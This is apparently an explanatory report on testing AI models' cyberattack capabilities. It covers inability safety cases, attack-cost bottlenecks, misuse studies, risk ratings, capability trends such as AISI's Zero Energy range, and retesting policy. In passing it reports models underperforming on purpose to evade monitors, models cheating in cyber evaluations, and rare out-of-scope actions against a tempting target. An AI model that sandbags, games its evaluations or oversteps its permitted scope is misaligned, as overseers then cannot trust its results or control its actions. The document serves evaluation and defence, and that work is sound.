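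For the known kinds, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The method is finding and exploiting software flaws, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as a water supplier. The paper's seven tiers of attacker run from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The developer must show that the model can't lift the data analyst to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

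Evaluators can't test this on a real water supplier, so they need a proxy task, which is one they can test in its place. The paper uses two sets of CTF puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each set has a threshold, the score at which the analyst would perform like an apprentice. Evaluators can find the threshold by having people from each tier attempt the puzzles with only an internet search, or by asking experts to estimate how those people would do.

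Finally, the evaluators run the tests. The model may work alone, get occasional help from an evaluator, or assist people from the relevant tier. Scores below the threshold support the claim about the data analyst.

Suppose that apprentices solve 12 of 40 puzzles unaided and data analysts using the model solve 6. The 95% confidence intervals are about 18–45% for the apprentices and 7–29% for the analysts, so the result doesn't rule out that the two groups are equally good. The developer might still report that the analysts stayed well below the apprentices. An inability argument needs a test large enough to show a difference, because an inconclusive result from a small test will look reassuring whatever the model can do.

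Goemans and colleagues use the word "defeater" for anything that would break a step of the argument. The main ones are below.

| Step | What has to be true | What would defeat it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate known from new attacks | The developer notices new kinds in time | Harm spreads too fast, or the developer won't withdraw a profitable product | An emergency plan written before release |
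| Choose the risk models | The list includes the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Governments keep some attack methods secret | Help from national security agencies |
| Choose the proxy tasks | A model that fails them would also fail at the real attack | Evaluators pick tasks that the model fails, or separate scores hide what combined skills can do | Outside review of the tasks |
| Set the threshold | Scores match the tiers of real attackers | Volunteers in a study lack attackers' motives and constraints | Experiments checked against expert estimates |
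| Run the tests | Evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Attackers have better data or tools, or the model underperforms on purpose | More elicitation, and a lower threshold to leave a margin |

The argument works only if every step is true. If each of six claims has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, all six are true only 74% of the time. The paper treats its claims as simply true or false and leaves probabilities to later work. A developer who estimated them would at least show readers which step it was least sure of.

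### Starting with the easiest scenarios

Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers test at least the easiest risk models, those in which an attacker needs the least sophisticated help to do serious harm. A model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones either, so the developer doesn't have to test hundreds of scenarios. If the model can help with an easy one, the developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to help an attacker do serious harm, whatever further tests show.

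This assumes that models and people find roughly the same scenarios harder than others, but models' abilities are uneven. The risk also depends on who is using the model. In most of the failed runs that Koyalwar read, the model had attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish. A data analyst would probably get stuck there too, while an expert might finish the job quickly. So a model can be nearly useless to weak attackers and still save strong ones a lot of work. A developer should therefore add at least one scenario in which a skilled person uses the model and takes over when it fails.

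### Picking tasks that the model fails

The most awkward defeater is that evaluators could choose tasks the model does badly. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on cyberattack tasks, and Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could influence which tasks evaluators choose.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 puzzles. The evaluators examine those 40 closely, because the successes are alarming, and discard many of them as unrealistic or faulty. They also trim the set to save money. If the model failed all 30 remaining puzzles, the formula for a run of failures puts its success rate below 10% with 95% confidence, even though it solved 40% of the original set.

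The formula assumes that nobody selected the cases by their results, and a reader of the final report can't tell whether that is true. The paper suggests having outsiders validate the choice of tasks. It would be even better if the outsiders chose the tasks before any model had attempted them, and if the developer published a list of any tasks it later removed, with a reason for each.

Counting refusals as failures has a similar effect. An inability argument is about what a model could do without safeguards, and a refusal is a safeguard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from biology. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score was 90%. The higher figure is an upper limit, since the model would have got some of those questions wrong,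 but relying on the lower one would have given a false sense of safety.

The last defeater in the table, deliberate underperformance, has become harder to dismiss. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI reports that Astra, when told to evade the company's monitors, could underperform in tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted, but it means a developer can't offer a clean monitoring record as proof that a low score is genuine. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model further on correct solutions, which should raise the score if the model was holding back. This can fail, for instance if the example solutions don't suit the model.

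Safety cases also suit AI less well than they suit aircraft. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification and can analyse its parts. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it, and that an organisation building on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. A claim that a model is unable to do something therefore applies only to the version tested and the testing methods used.

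### Google DeepMind's search for the costly stages

Goemans and colleagues do not specify which tasks a developer should test. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind answer this question by looking at what attackers do and what it costs them. They argue that AI's main danger is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap.

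The team began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence staff. These seem to come largely from groups using Google's Gemini models, so they may not be typical of attackers who use other models. From these cases and records of past attacks, the team picked seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two common kinds of attack on websites, and attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws. They favoured attacks that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI.

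The team next looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most. It drew on records of real break-ins and surveyed ten of Google's attack specialists about 13 famous incidents. Each specialist estimated how many working days and how much money every stage of an attack would take a typical Google security expert without AI. The team priced a year of that expert's time at $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

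| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of the cost | Incidents in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious software | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain a foothold | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Makes the foothold last | 3% | 2 |
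| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 18% | 5 |

On these figures, a model that made exploitation free would cut the cost of an attack by about a tenth on average, while one that made weaponization free would cut it by more than a third. A low score is therefore stronger evidence of low risk when it comes from an expensive stage. The estimates are rough, though, and they are based on an expert at Google. A data analyst who can't do one of the cheap stages would value help with it far more than its 3% or 10% share of the cost suggests.

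The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks. Because the challenges came from the private library of a testing firm, Pattern Labs, contamination was unlikely. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report success rates by skill. The percentages fit the counts below.

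| Skill | Success rate | Likely count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding discovery and identification) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering | 11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% | 1 of 16 |

The team assigned every test to a stage of an attack to see which stages existing tests neglected. The company had found similar gaps when it compared its task list with published benchmarks. The team concluded that published tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and often overlook reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access. Gemini did worst at exploiting flaws and best at operational security, so a developer who relied on the usual tests would have mainly measured the model's weakest skill and had little evidence about its strongest. The ranking of skills is uncertain because the groups of tests are small and may differ in difficulty,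 but the gap in published tests doesn't depend on that ranking.

The team judged that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities", and that current AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. That was a reasonable inability argument for one model in early 2025. However, some of the model's failures were wrong command options and repeated small variations on a failed attempt, which better elicitation might have reduced.

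The score of 11 out of 50 is out of date and shouldn't be treated as evidence of weakness in newer models. Later in 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that results on its CTF tests had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

### What capability scores leave out

Even a reliable capability score doesn't measure two factors that Lukošiūtė and Swanda want considered as well, whether attackers adopt the model and how much harm results. In their phishing example, besides the FBI figures, they cite an industry group that saw phishing drop suddenly after March 2023 and attributed the drop to the closure of a free service for registering website names. If so, free website names mattered more to phishers than well-written emails.

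They tried their approach on a use developers had already seen: attackers asking a chatbot for help with individual technical tasks. They wrote 100 requests based on known attackers' methods and phrased them neutrally, as a system administrator might. They also wrote a version of each that stated the malicious purpose. They then put the requests to three leading models of 2024, five times each.

| Model | Answered the neutral requests | Answered when the purpose was stated | Correct on the neutral requests |
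|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 68% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 81% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that the risk was moderate, though a reader who saw only these scores might think it was high. The chatbots' help made attackers somewhat faster and known techniques easier to learn, but it didn't let attackers reach many more targets, evade defences better or do anything new. Attackers still needed enough knowledge to ask the right questions.

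The test has clear limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It used only a hundred requests, and none covered how attackers first get in or move between machines. A program graded many of the answers by looking for expected words. The adoption and harm factors have no numbers attached, so two careful people could apply the framework to the same results and disagree about whether the risk was moderate.

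The finding may still be right for the use it covered. Current models would presumably answer more of the questions correctly, but an attacker who has to ask for each step, understand the reply and carry it out is still limited by their own time and skill. The paper says that a much higher score from an open-weight model without safety training would be more worrying.

The finding doesn't apply to systems that do the work themselves, for reasons that follow from the paper's own factors. A system that runs without a person guiding each step can work on many targets at once, and it may cost less than the people it replaces. OpenAI's specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, gives some idea of the cost. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch, a project that examined 948 potential flaws in Linux, a widely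 used operating system, cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. At Google's figure of $500,000 a year, an expert costs around $2,000 per working day.

These figures are second-hand and may omit staff costs, and the project was defensive. They still suggest that cost, which helped keep the risk moderate in 2025, has changed greatly for some tasks.

The inability argument also overlooks cost. Suppose each successful attack earns a criminal $1,000. Hiring a skilled person for $500 per target, with a 30% success rate, loses the criminal an average of $200 per target. Using a model that costs $2 per target and succeeds 1% of the time earns $8 per target. The model would pass the safety case's test because it is far less capable than the skilled person, even though it makes the attack profitable. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for a framework that covers larger and more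 frequent attacks as well as more skilled ones. Until developers have such a framework, they should report the cost per success alongside the success rate.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection is therefore stronger against inferring high risk from high test scores than against inferring low risk from low ones. A high score doesn't establish high risk, because attackers may have no use for the ability. But if a model truly can't do something, no attacker can use it for that. Low scores are common, though, and true inability is much harder to establish.

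### Models rated High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for model abilities that could cause severe harm. Its second-highest level is High, below Critical, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A model can reach High by developing working remote attacks on previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says Astra meets the Critical threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage.

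In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models High. The Next Web reports the same rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version specialised for security work. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI rated Astra Critical when it released the model on 3 September. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is also rated Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

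The inability argument failed for Astra with the August announcement. The developer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so the argument fails as soon as the developer can't rule the ability out, even if nobody has proved that the model has it.

The ratings also show that a moderate benchmark score is weak evidence of low misuse risk, because an attacker needs only some attempts to work. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on the ExploitGym benchmark and its predecessor scored 32.1%. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Cyber Critical even though it failed more than half of the benchmark.

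For models at this level, the safety case has to rest on control, mainly safeguards and limits on who gets access. OpenAI is offering GPT-6 Cyber first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a vetted programme it describes as being for authorised security testing, and plans to open it to the rest of the programme. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the restriction to concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks if the wrong people got it. Help Net Security lists safeguards including checks that block high-risk help, monitoring for actions the customer hasn't authorised, and protection against stolen login details.

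Astra is in a different position because far more people can use it. The case that its misuse risk is low depends more on refusals, filters that check requests and answers, and monitoring. Evaluators have to test these safeguards as attackers would, by trying many times. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI runs one test of this kind, in which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

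The requests used to test refusals also have to be realistic. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's study, GPT-4 answered only 13% of the blunt requests in an older benchmark, such as how to hack into someone's accounts, but 99% of the neutral ones. A developer who tested refusals with only blunt requests would have greatly overestimated how well they prevent misuse. Neutral requests are hard to block because most people who send them have legitimate reasons.

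A control argument also has to cover what the model does by itself. OpenAI reports that in a test with a tempting target outside the permitted area, GPT-6 Cyber left the target alone in 99.93% of runs without special instructions and in all runs with them. If real use resembled the test, the model would commit about seven violations in every 10,000 runs without those instructions.

The Vanguard USA, again relaying TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If those models are good enough for the attackers' purposes, restricting a better one does less to reduce the risk. How much less depends on how capable the open models are.

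### Where inability can still be argued

A claim of inability is always relative to a threshold, and developers still make such claims about models below the highest one. When OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High, it also claimed that the model couldn't do what defines Critical. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but argues in the same document that it falls short of Critical in biology, partly because it scored below the threshold on all four of the current tests. OpenAI can't make the same argument about Astra in cybersecurity because the framework has no level above Critical.

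A developer might still argue that a Critical model can't do some particular task, but there are fewer and fewer such tasks. Work on industrial equipment once looked like an example, since little training text covers it. Help Net Security quotes an executive at Dragos, an industrial security firm that works with OpenAI, as saying that a leading model found two previously unknown flaws in a mock power plant's engineering software after being told almost nothing about the plant. This is one account from a business partner and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show that the model can do this reliably, but it is enough to refute a flat claim that models can't do it.

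Other gaps come from missing tests. The ranges described earlier had no active defenders, so neither failures nor successes there can show how a model would do against a watchful SOC. A developer should call such abilities untested, because calling them weaknesses implies that someone tested them.

The argument remains most plausible for small models, and for older ones whose results hold up when evaluators retest them with current tools. It is also most needed for open-weight models. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and the developer can't choose its users or monitor what they do, so it can't rely on control. A claim that such a developer could reasonably defend might read as follows:

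> This 8-billion-parameter model doesn't enable a technical non-expert with $1,000 and four weeks to find and exploit unknown flaws in web applications as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can. An outside laboratory chose 300 tasks before testing began, then tested the model with refusals removed, after further training on security tasks, and with the best public scaffolds available in October 2026. We make no claim about skilled users or other kinds of attack.

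Anyone who downloads the model can do this further training, so a developer who tests only the published version measures the weakest form of the model that an attacker will use.

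## Deciding how long a finding lasts and when to test again

A gap record describes one system at one time. If the company tests its assistant in March, the results apply to the model version, the tools it had, and the alerts the company was receiving then. By September the provider may have replaced the model, an engineer may have connected the cloud logs, and the company may have bought a firm whose staff use different software. Any of these changes could remove a weakness or create one.

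A misuse finding can expire even if the model stays the same. Someone may publish a better scaffold for it, or prices may fall until an attacker can afford a much larger budget. A claim about models in general, such as "models can't take over a well-defended network", expires as soon as any model does it.

### How fast attacking skills improve

AISI has tracked this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes at a given success rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI used tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then used each model's success rates across the tasks to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which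 was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. If the best model's horizon is *H*, the level that would cause concern is *T*, and the horizon doubles every *d* months, models reach that level after *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months. Going from one hour to eight hours takes three doublings, which is 24 months at the November rate and about 14 at the February rate. The revision would therefore take about ten months off the time a developer expected to have before models reached eight hours.

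Two models then exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. By May 2026, about eight months later, AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. This comparison overstates the jump somewhat, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model at cyber tasks when it came out.

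AISI doesn't know whether these two models marked the start of a faster trend or a single jump. It also warns that the fitted curve is not a prediction. Only six tasks are long enough to test the top of the range, few of those have been timed with human experts, and the estimate depends on a small number of models. Leaving out any one model puts the February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the three doublings would take 12 to 15 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

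The doubling time also depends partly on how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) the test allows. AISI set a limit of 2.5 million per task so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, the latest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast the leading models appear to improve, as well as how capable they appear. A developer therefore shouldn't use the doubling time to calculate an expiry date to the month.

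### Zero Energy

The clearest example of a short-lived finding came on 1 December 2026, when AISI published results from a new cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The simulated network separates corporate, management and research systems, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. A model starts without login details and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

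AISI had built a route to the goal into The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate range that Claude Mythos Preview had completed in the spring. It did not build one into Zero Energy, so nobody knew beforehand that a route existed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
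| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in some headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this range is probably at least 78%.

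OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about eight weeks after Sol's general release. Someone who tested Sol in July and concluded that the best available models couldn't solve this range would have been right for about two months.

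AISI itself had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a range it had spent five months building, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had also raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports, but models still improved faster than it forecast. Few evaluators have better data than AISI, so others should be wary of any expiry date they calculate from a trend. Such a date is a deadline for retesting, and a new model may be a reason to test much sooner.

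The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security operations centre, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment.

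A mistake in the router's settings also helped the models. AISI had meant them to break into the outer machines first, but the error let them reach protected internal services directly. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and test models starting from outside the network and from inside it.

AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which someone using the public versions would have to get past.

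Even so, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide might have improved them. Both Astra models also devised and tested new techniques in a way AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. But the phrase applies to what the models can do in conditions like these, and they might succeed much less often against a watchful SOC.

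In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

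### Gaps found only in open-weight models

Evaluators often test open-weight models because they can run them privately and as often as they like. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how far these models lag behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on AISI's short tasks as the leading closed models of February. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

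A weakness found only in open models is therefore a poor guide to what the best closed models can't do. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can already handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as open models can. Open models may also overcome the weakness within months. If the same lag holds after GPT-6 Astra's release, an open model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027.

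AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps, and the lag varies a lot between tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model even when new. Kimi K3, a later open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed that range in one of ten attempts, according to a joint British and American assessment that NIST published. But it was far behind the leading American models on a test of developing attacks from 41 flaws in Chrome, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

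Open models can also make a known attack cheaper before they make any new attack possible. AISI estimates that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. If a developer had judged the risk low because each attempt cost too much, a drop of this size would be reason enough to reconsider.

One advantage of an open model for a defending company is that nobody else can change or withdraw a copy the company runs on its own machines. A test result for that copy stays valid until the company changes the system or its work changes. With a closed model, the provider can also make the result out of date by changing or withdrawing the model.

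### Whether defensive weaknesses last longer

AISI's doubling times come from attack tasks, so the company can't use them to predict when a new model will stop misreading empty searches. Progress there may well be slower. A program can check whether an attack reached its goal, which makes attack tasks convenient for both training and testing models. But whether an alert is harmless may depend on a fact that only the company knows, such as that the finance team logs in from abroad every March.

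Some evidence fits this expectation. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the leading models of February 2026 on AISI's short attacking tasks, but it failed Simbian's test of finding attacks in raw logs. In Canale's simulations, a newer language model still discarded a large share of the attacks it saw. Models also kept inventing software packages, which can harm defenders who install them, for at least three years.

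Other evidence suggests the opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 did very well on Splunk's incident questions, although it had apparently memorised some of the answers. When AISI's engineers used leading models to look for weaknesses in their own research platform, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. Finding it cost under £150, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government pilots have used such models to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in official systems.

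These defensive successes mostly involve finding flaws, which is also an attacker's skill, so old weaknesses in defensive flaw-finding should disappear about as quickly as they do in attacking tests. There is too little evidence to estimate how quickly weaknesses in sorting alerts disappear, because the Simbian and Splunk tests used different data and scoring, and neither followed a series of models over time. A fair comparison would test several generations of models on both finding flaws and sorting alerts, with new incidents each time.

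Until someone does this, the cause of failure recorded in the gap record is a better guide to how long a weakness will last. If the assistant misreads rare commands, the next model may well fix the problem. If it misses attacks because it can't search the cloud logs, no new model will help until an engineer connects them. If it doesn't know the company's own severity rules, someone has to write them down.

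### What should trigger a new test

The company could write the following triggers into its gap record.

| What changes | What could go wrong with the old finding | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| The model version or provider | The new model may be better at some tasks and worse at others | The fixed set of cases, then a full test before the assistant gets more authority |
| The instructions, tools or memory | A change that fixes one task may damage another | The fixed set, and a full test of the tasks the change was meant to improve |
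| The price or the budget | The assistant may finish investigations it used to abandon | The cases that reached the old limit |
| The work, such as a new type of alert | The old cases no longer resemble the real ones | New cases, written before the assistant handles this work |
| Attackers' methods | The planted attacks may be out of date | New planted attacks |
| An unexpected incident | The recorded error rate may be too low | The affected task, with varied versions of the incident |
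| Nothing, for six months | Small changes may have gone unnoticed | The full test |

Six months is a judgement, and a company whose assistant can only draft notes could wait longer. A new model from another provider may be a reason to try that model on tasks marked "do not use", where the company could benefit if the new model doesn't have the same weakness. It needn't trigger a full test of the assistant.

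Misuse findings need a wider set of triggers for review, because attackers can choose any model. Evaluators should reconsider a finding when a developer releases a new leading model or a strong open-weight one, when someone publishes a much better scaffold, or when prices fall sharply. If the leading models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so a finding that depended on a narrow margin may not hold for six months.

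A model can also change without getting a new name. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed only one of AISI's two ranges, The Last Ones, while a later version with the same name completed both. If a provider doesn't announce such changes, the company should run the fixed set every week.

### The fixed set of cases

Running the full test after every small change would cost too much, especially if people have to grade the notes. A smaller, fixed set of cases can show whether something has changed. AISI similarly keeps 70 of its 96 short tasks as a fixed subset so that it can compare new models with old ones.

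The company might draw 100 cases at random from its private test and always run them with the same budget and grading. It should run the old and new versions side by side and compare them case by case. Suppose the old version gets 90 right and the new one gets 83. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 83–94% and 74–89%), so the totals alone aren't enough to conclude that the new version is worse. But suppose the versions disagree on only nine cases, and the old one is right on eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The company should then hold back the new version and find out what went wrong.

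Rerunning the analysts' collection of misjudged alerts can help show whether a known weakness is gone, but chance can make the results misleading. If the assistant gets a certain kind of alert right half the time, about half of the cases it failed once will pass on the next run even if nothing has changed. Running each case several times and adding only the consistent failures to the collection avoids most of this problem.

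A fixed set of 100 cases is too small to detect rare errors such as forbidden closures, and engineers may gradually tune the instructions to those cases. The company should therefore use this set to decide when to investigate or withdraw a change, and test the assistant on new cases before giving it more authority.

Apparent improvements also need checking. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a weakness suddenly disappears from the company's results, someone should read a few transcripts to make sure the assistant investigated the alerts and didn't find the answers some other way.

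### Correcting the record after deployment

Real use can reveal errors that a test missed, if someone looks for them. Suppose the company lets the assistant close alerts of the eight types it handles best. Based on the gap record, the company expects 0.3 wrongly closed attacks a day, and analysts recheck one closed alert in twenty, chosen at random. Over 90 days, they should find one or two of these attacks.

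Suppose the analysts find five missed attacks. If the recorded rate of 0.3 a day were right, they would find five or more only about 1% of the time. Multiplying by twenty gives an estimate of 100 missed attacks in 90 days, or 1.1 a day, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.6. The true figure could be higher, because the analysts may have missed some attacks during the rechecks too. The company should go back to reviewing closures while it looks for the cause, and replace the recorded rate with the new estimate.

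The company should treat attacks discovered in other ways differently. Suppose a customer reports stolen data and the company traces the theft to an alert that the assistant closed. That case wasn't selected at random, so the company can't multiply it by twenty, but it can use the case to correct other parts of the record. For example, the loss may be much larger than the company had assumed, which would raise the required catch rate, or the analyst who was supposed to notice such errors may never have seen the alert.

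A quarter without error reports doesn't prove that the assistant is working well. If the record lists "nobody" as the person who would notice an error in a task, the company would expect no reports however often the assistant failed. Its only evidence about that task comes from random rechecks and planted attacks.

Reports of other organisations' incidents would help, because a company may wait years to see a rare failure in its own system. The British government is considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to ITPro. However, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, points out that the government has set no timetable and that any duty to report might fall only on operators of essential services, leaving out the AI companies. For now, a company that wants to learn from others' failures will mostly have to rely on what they choose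 to publish and turn those anecdotes into its own tests.
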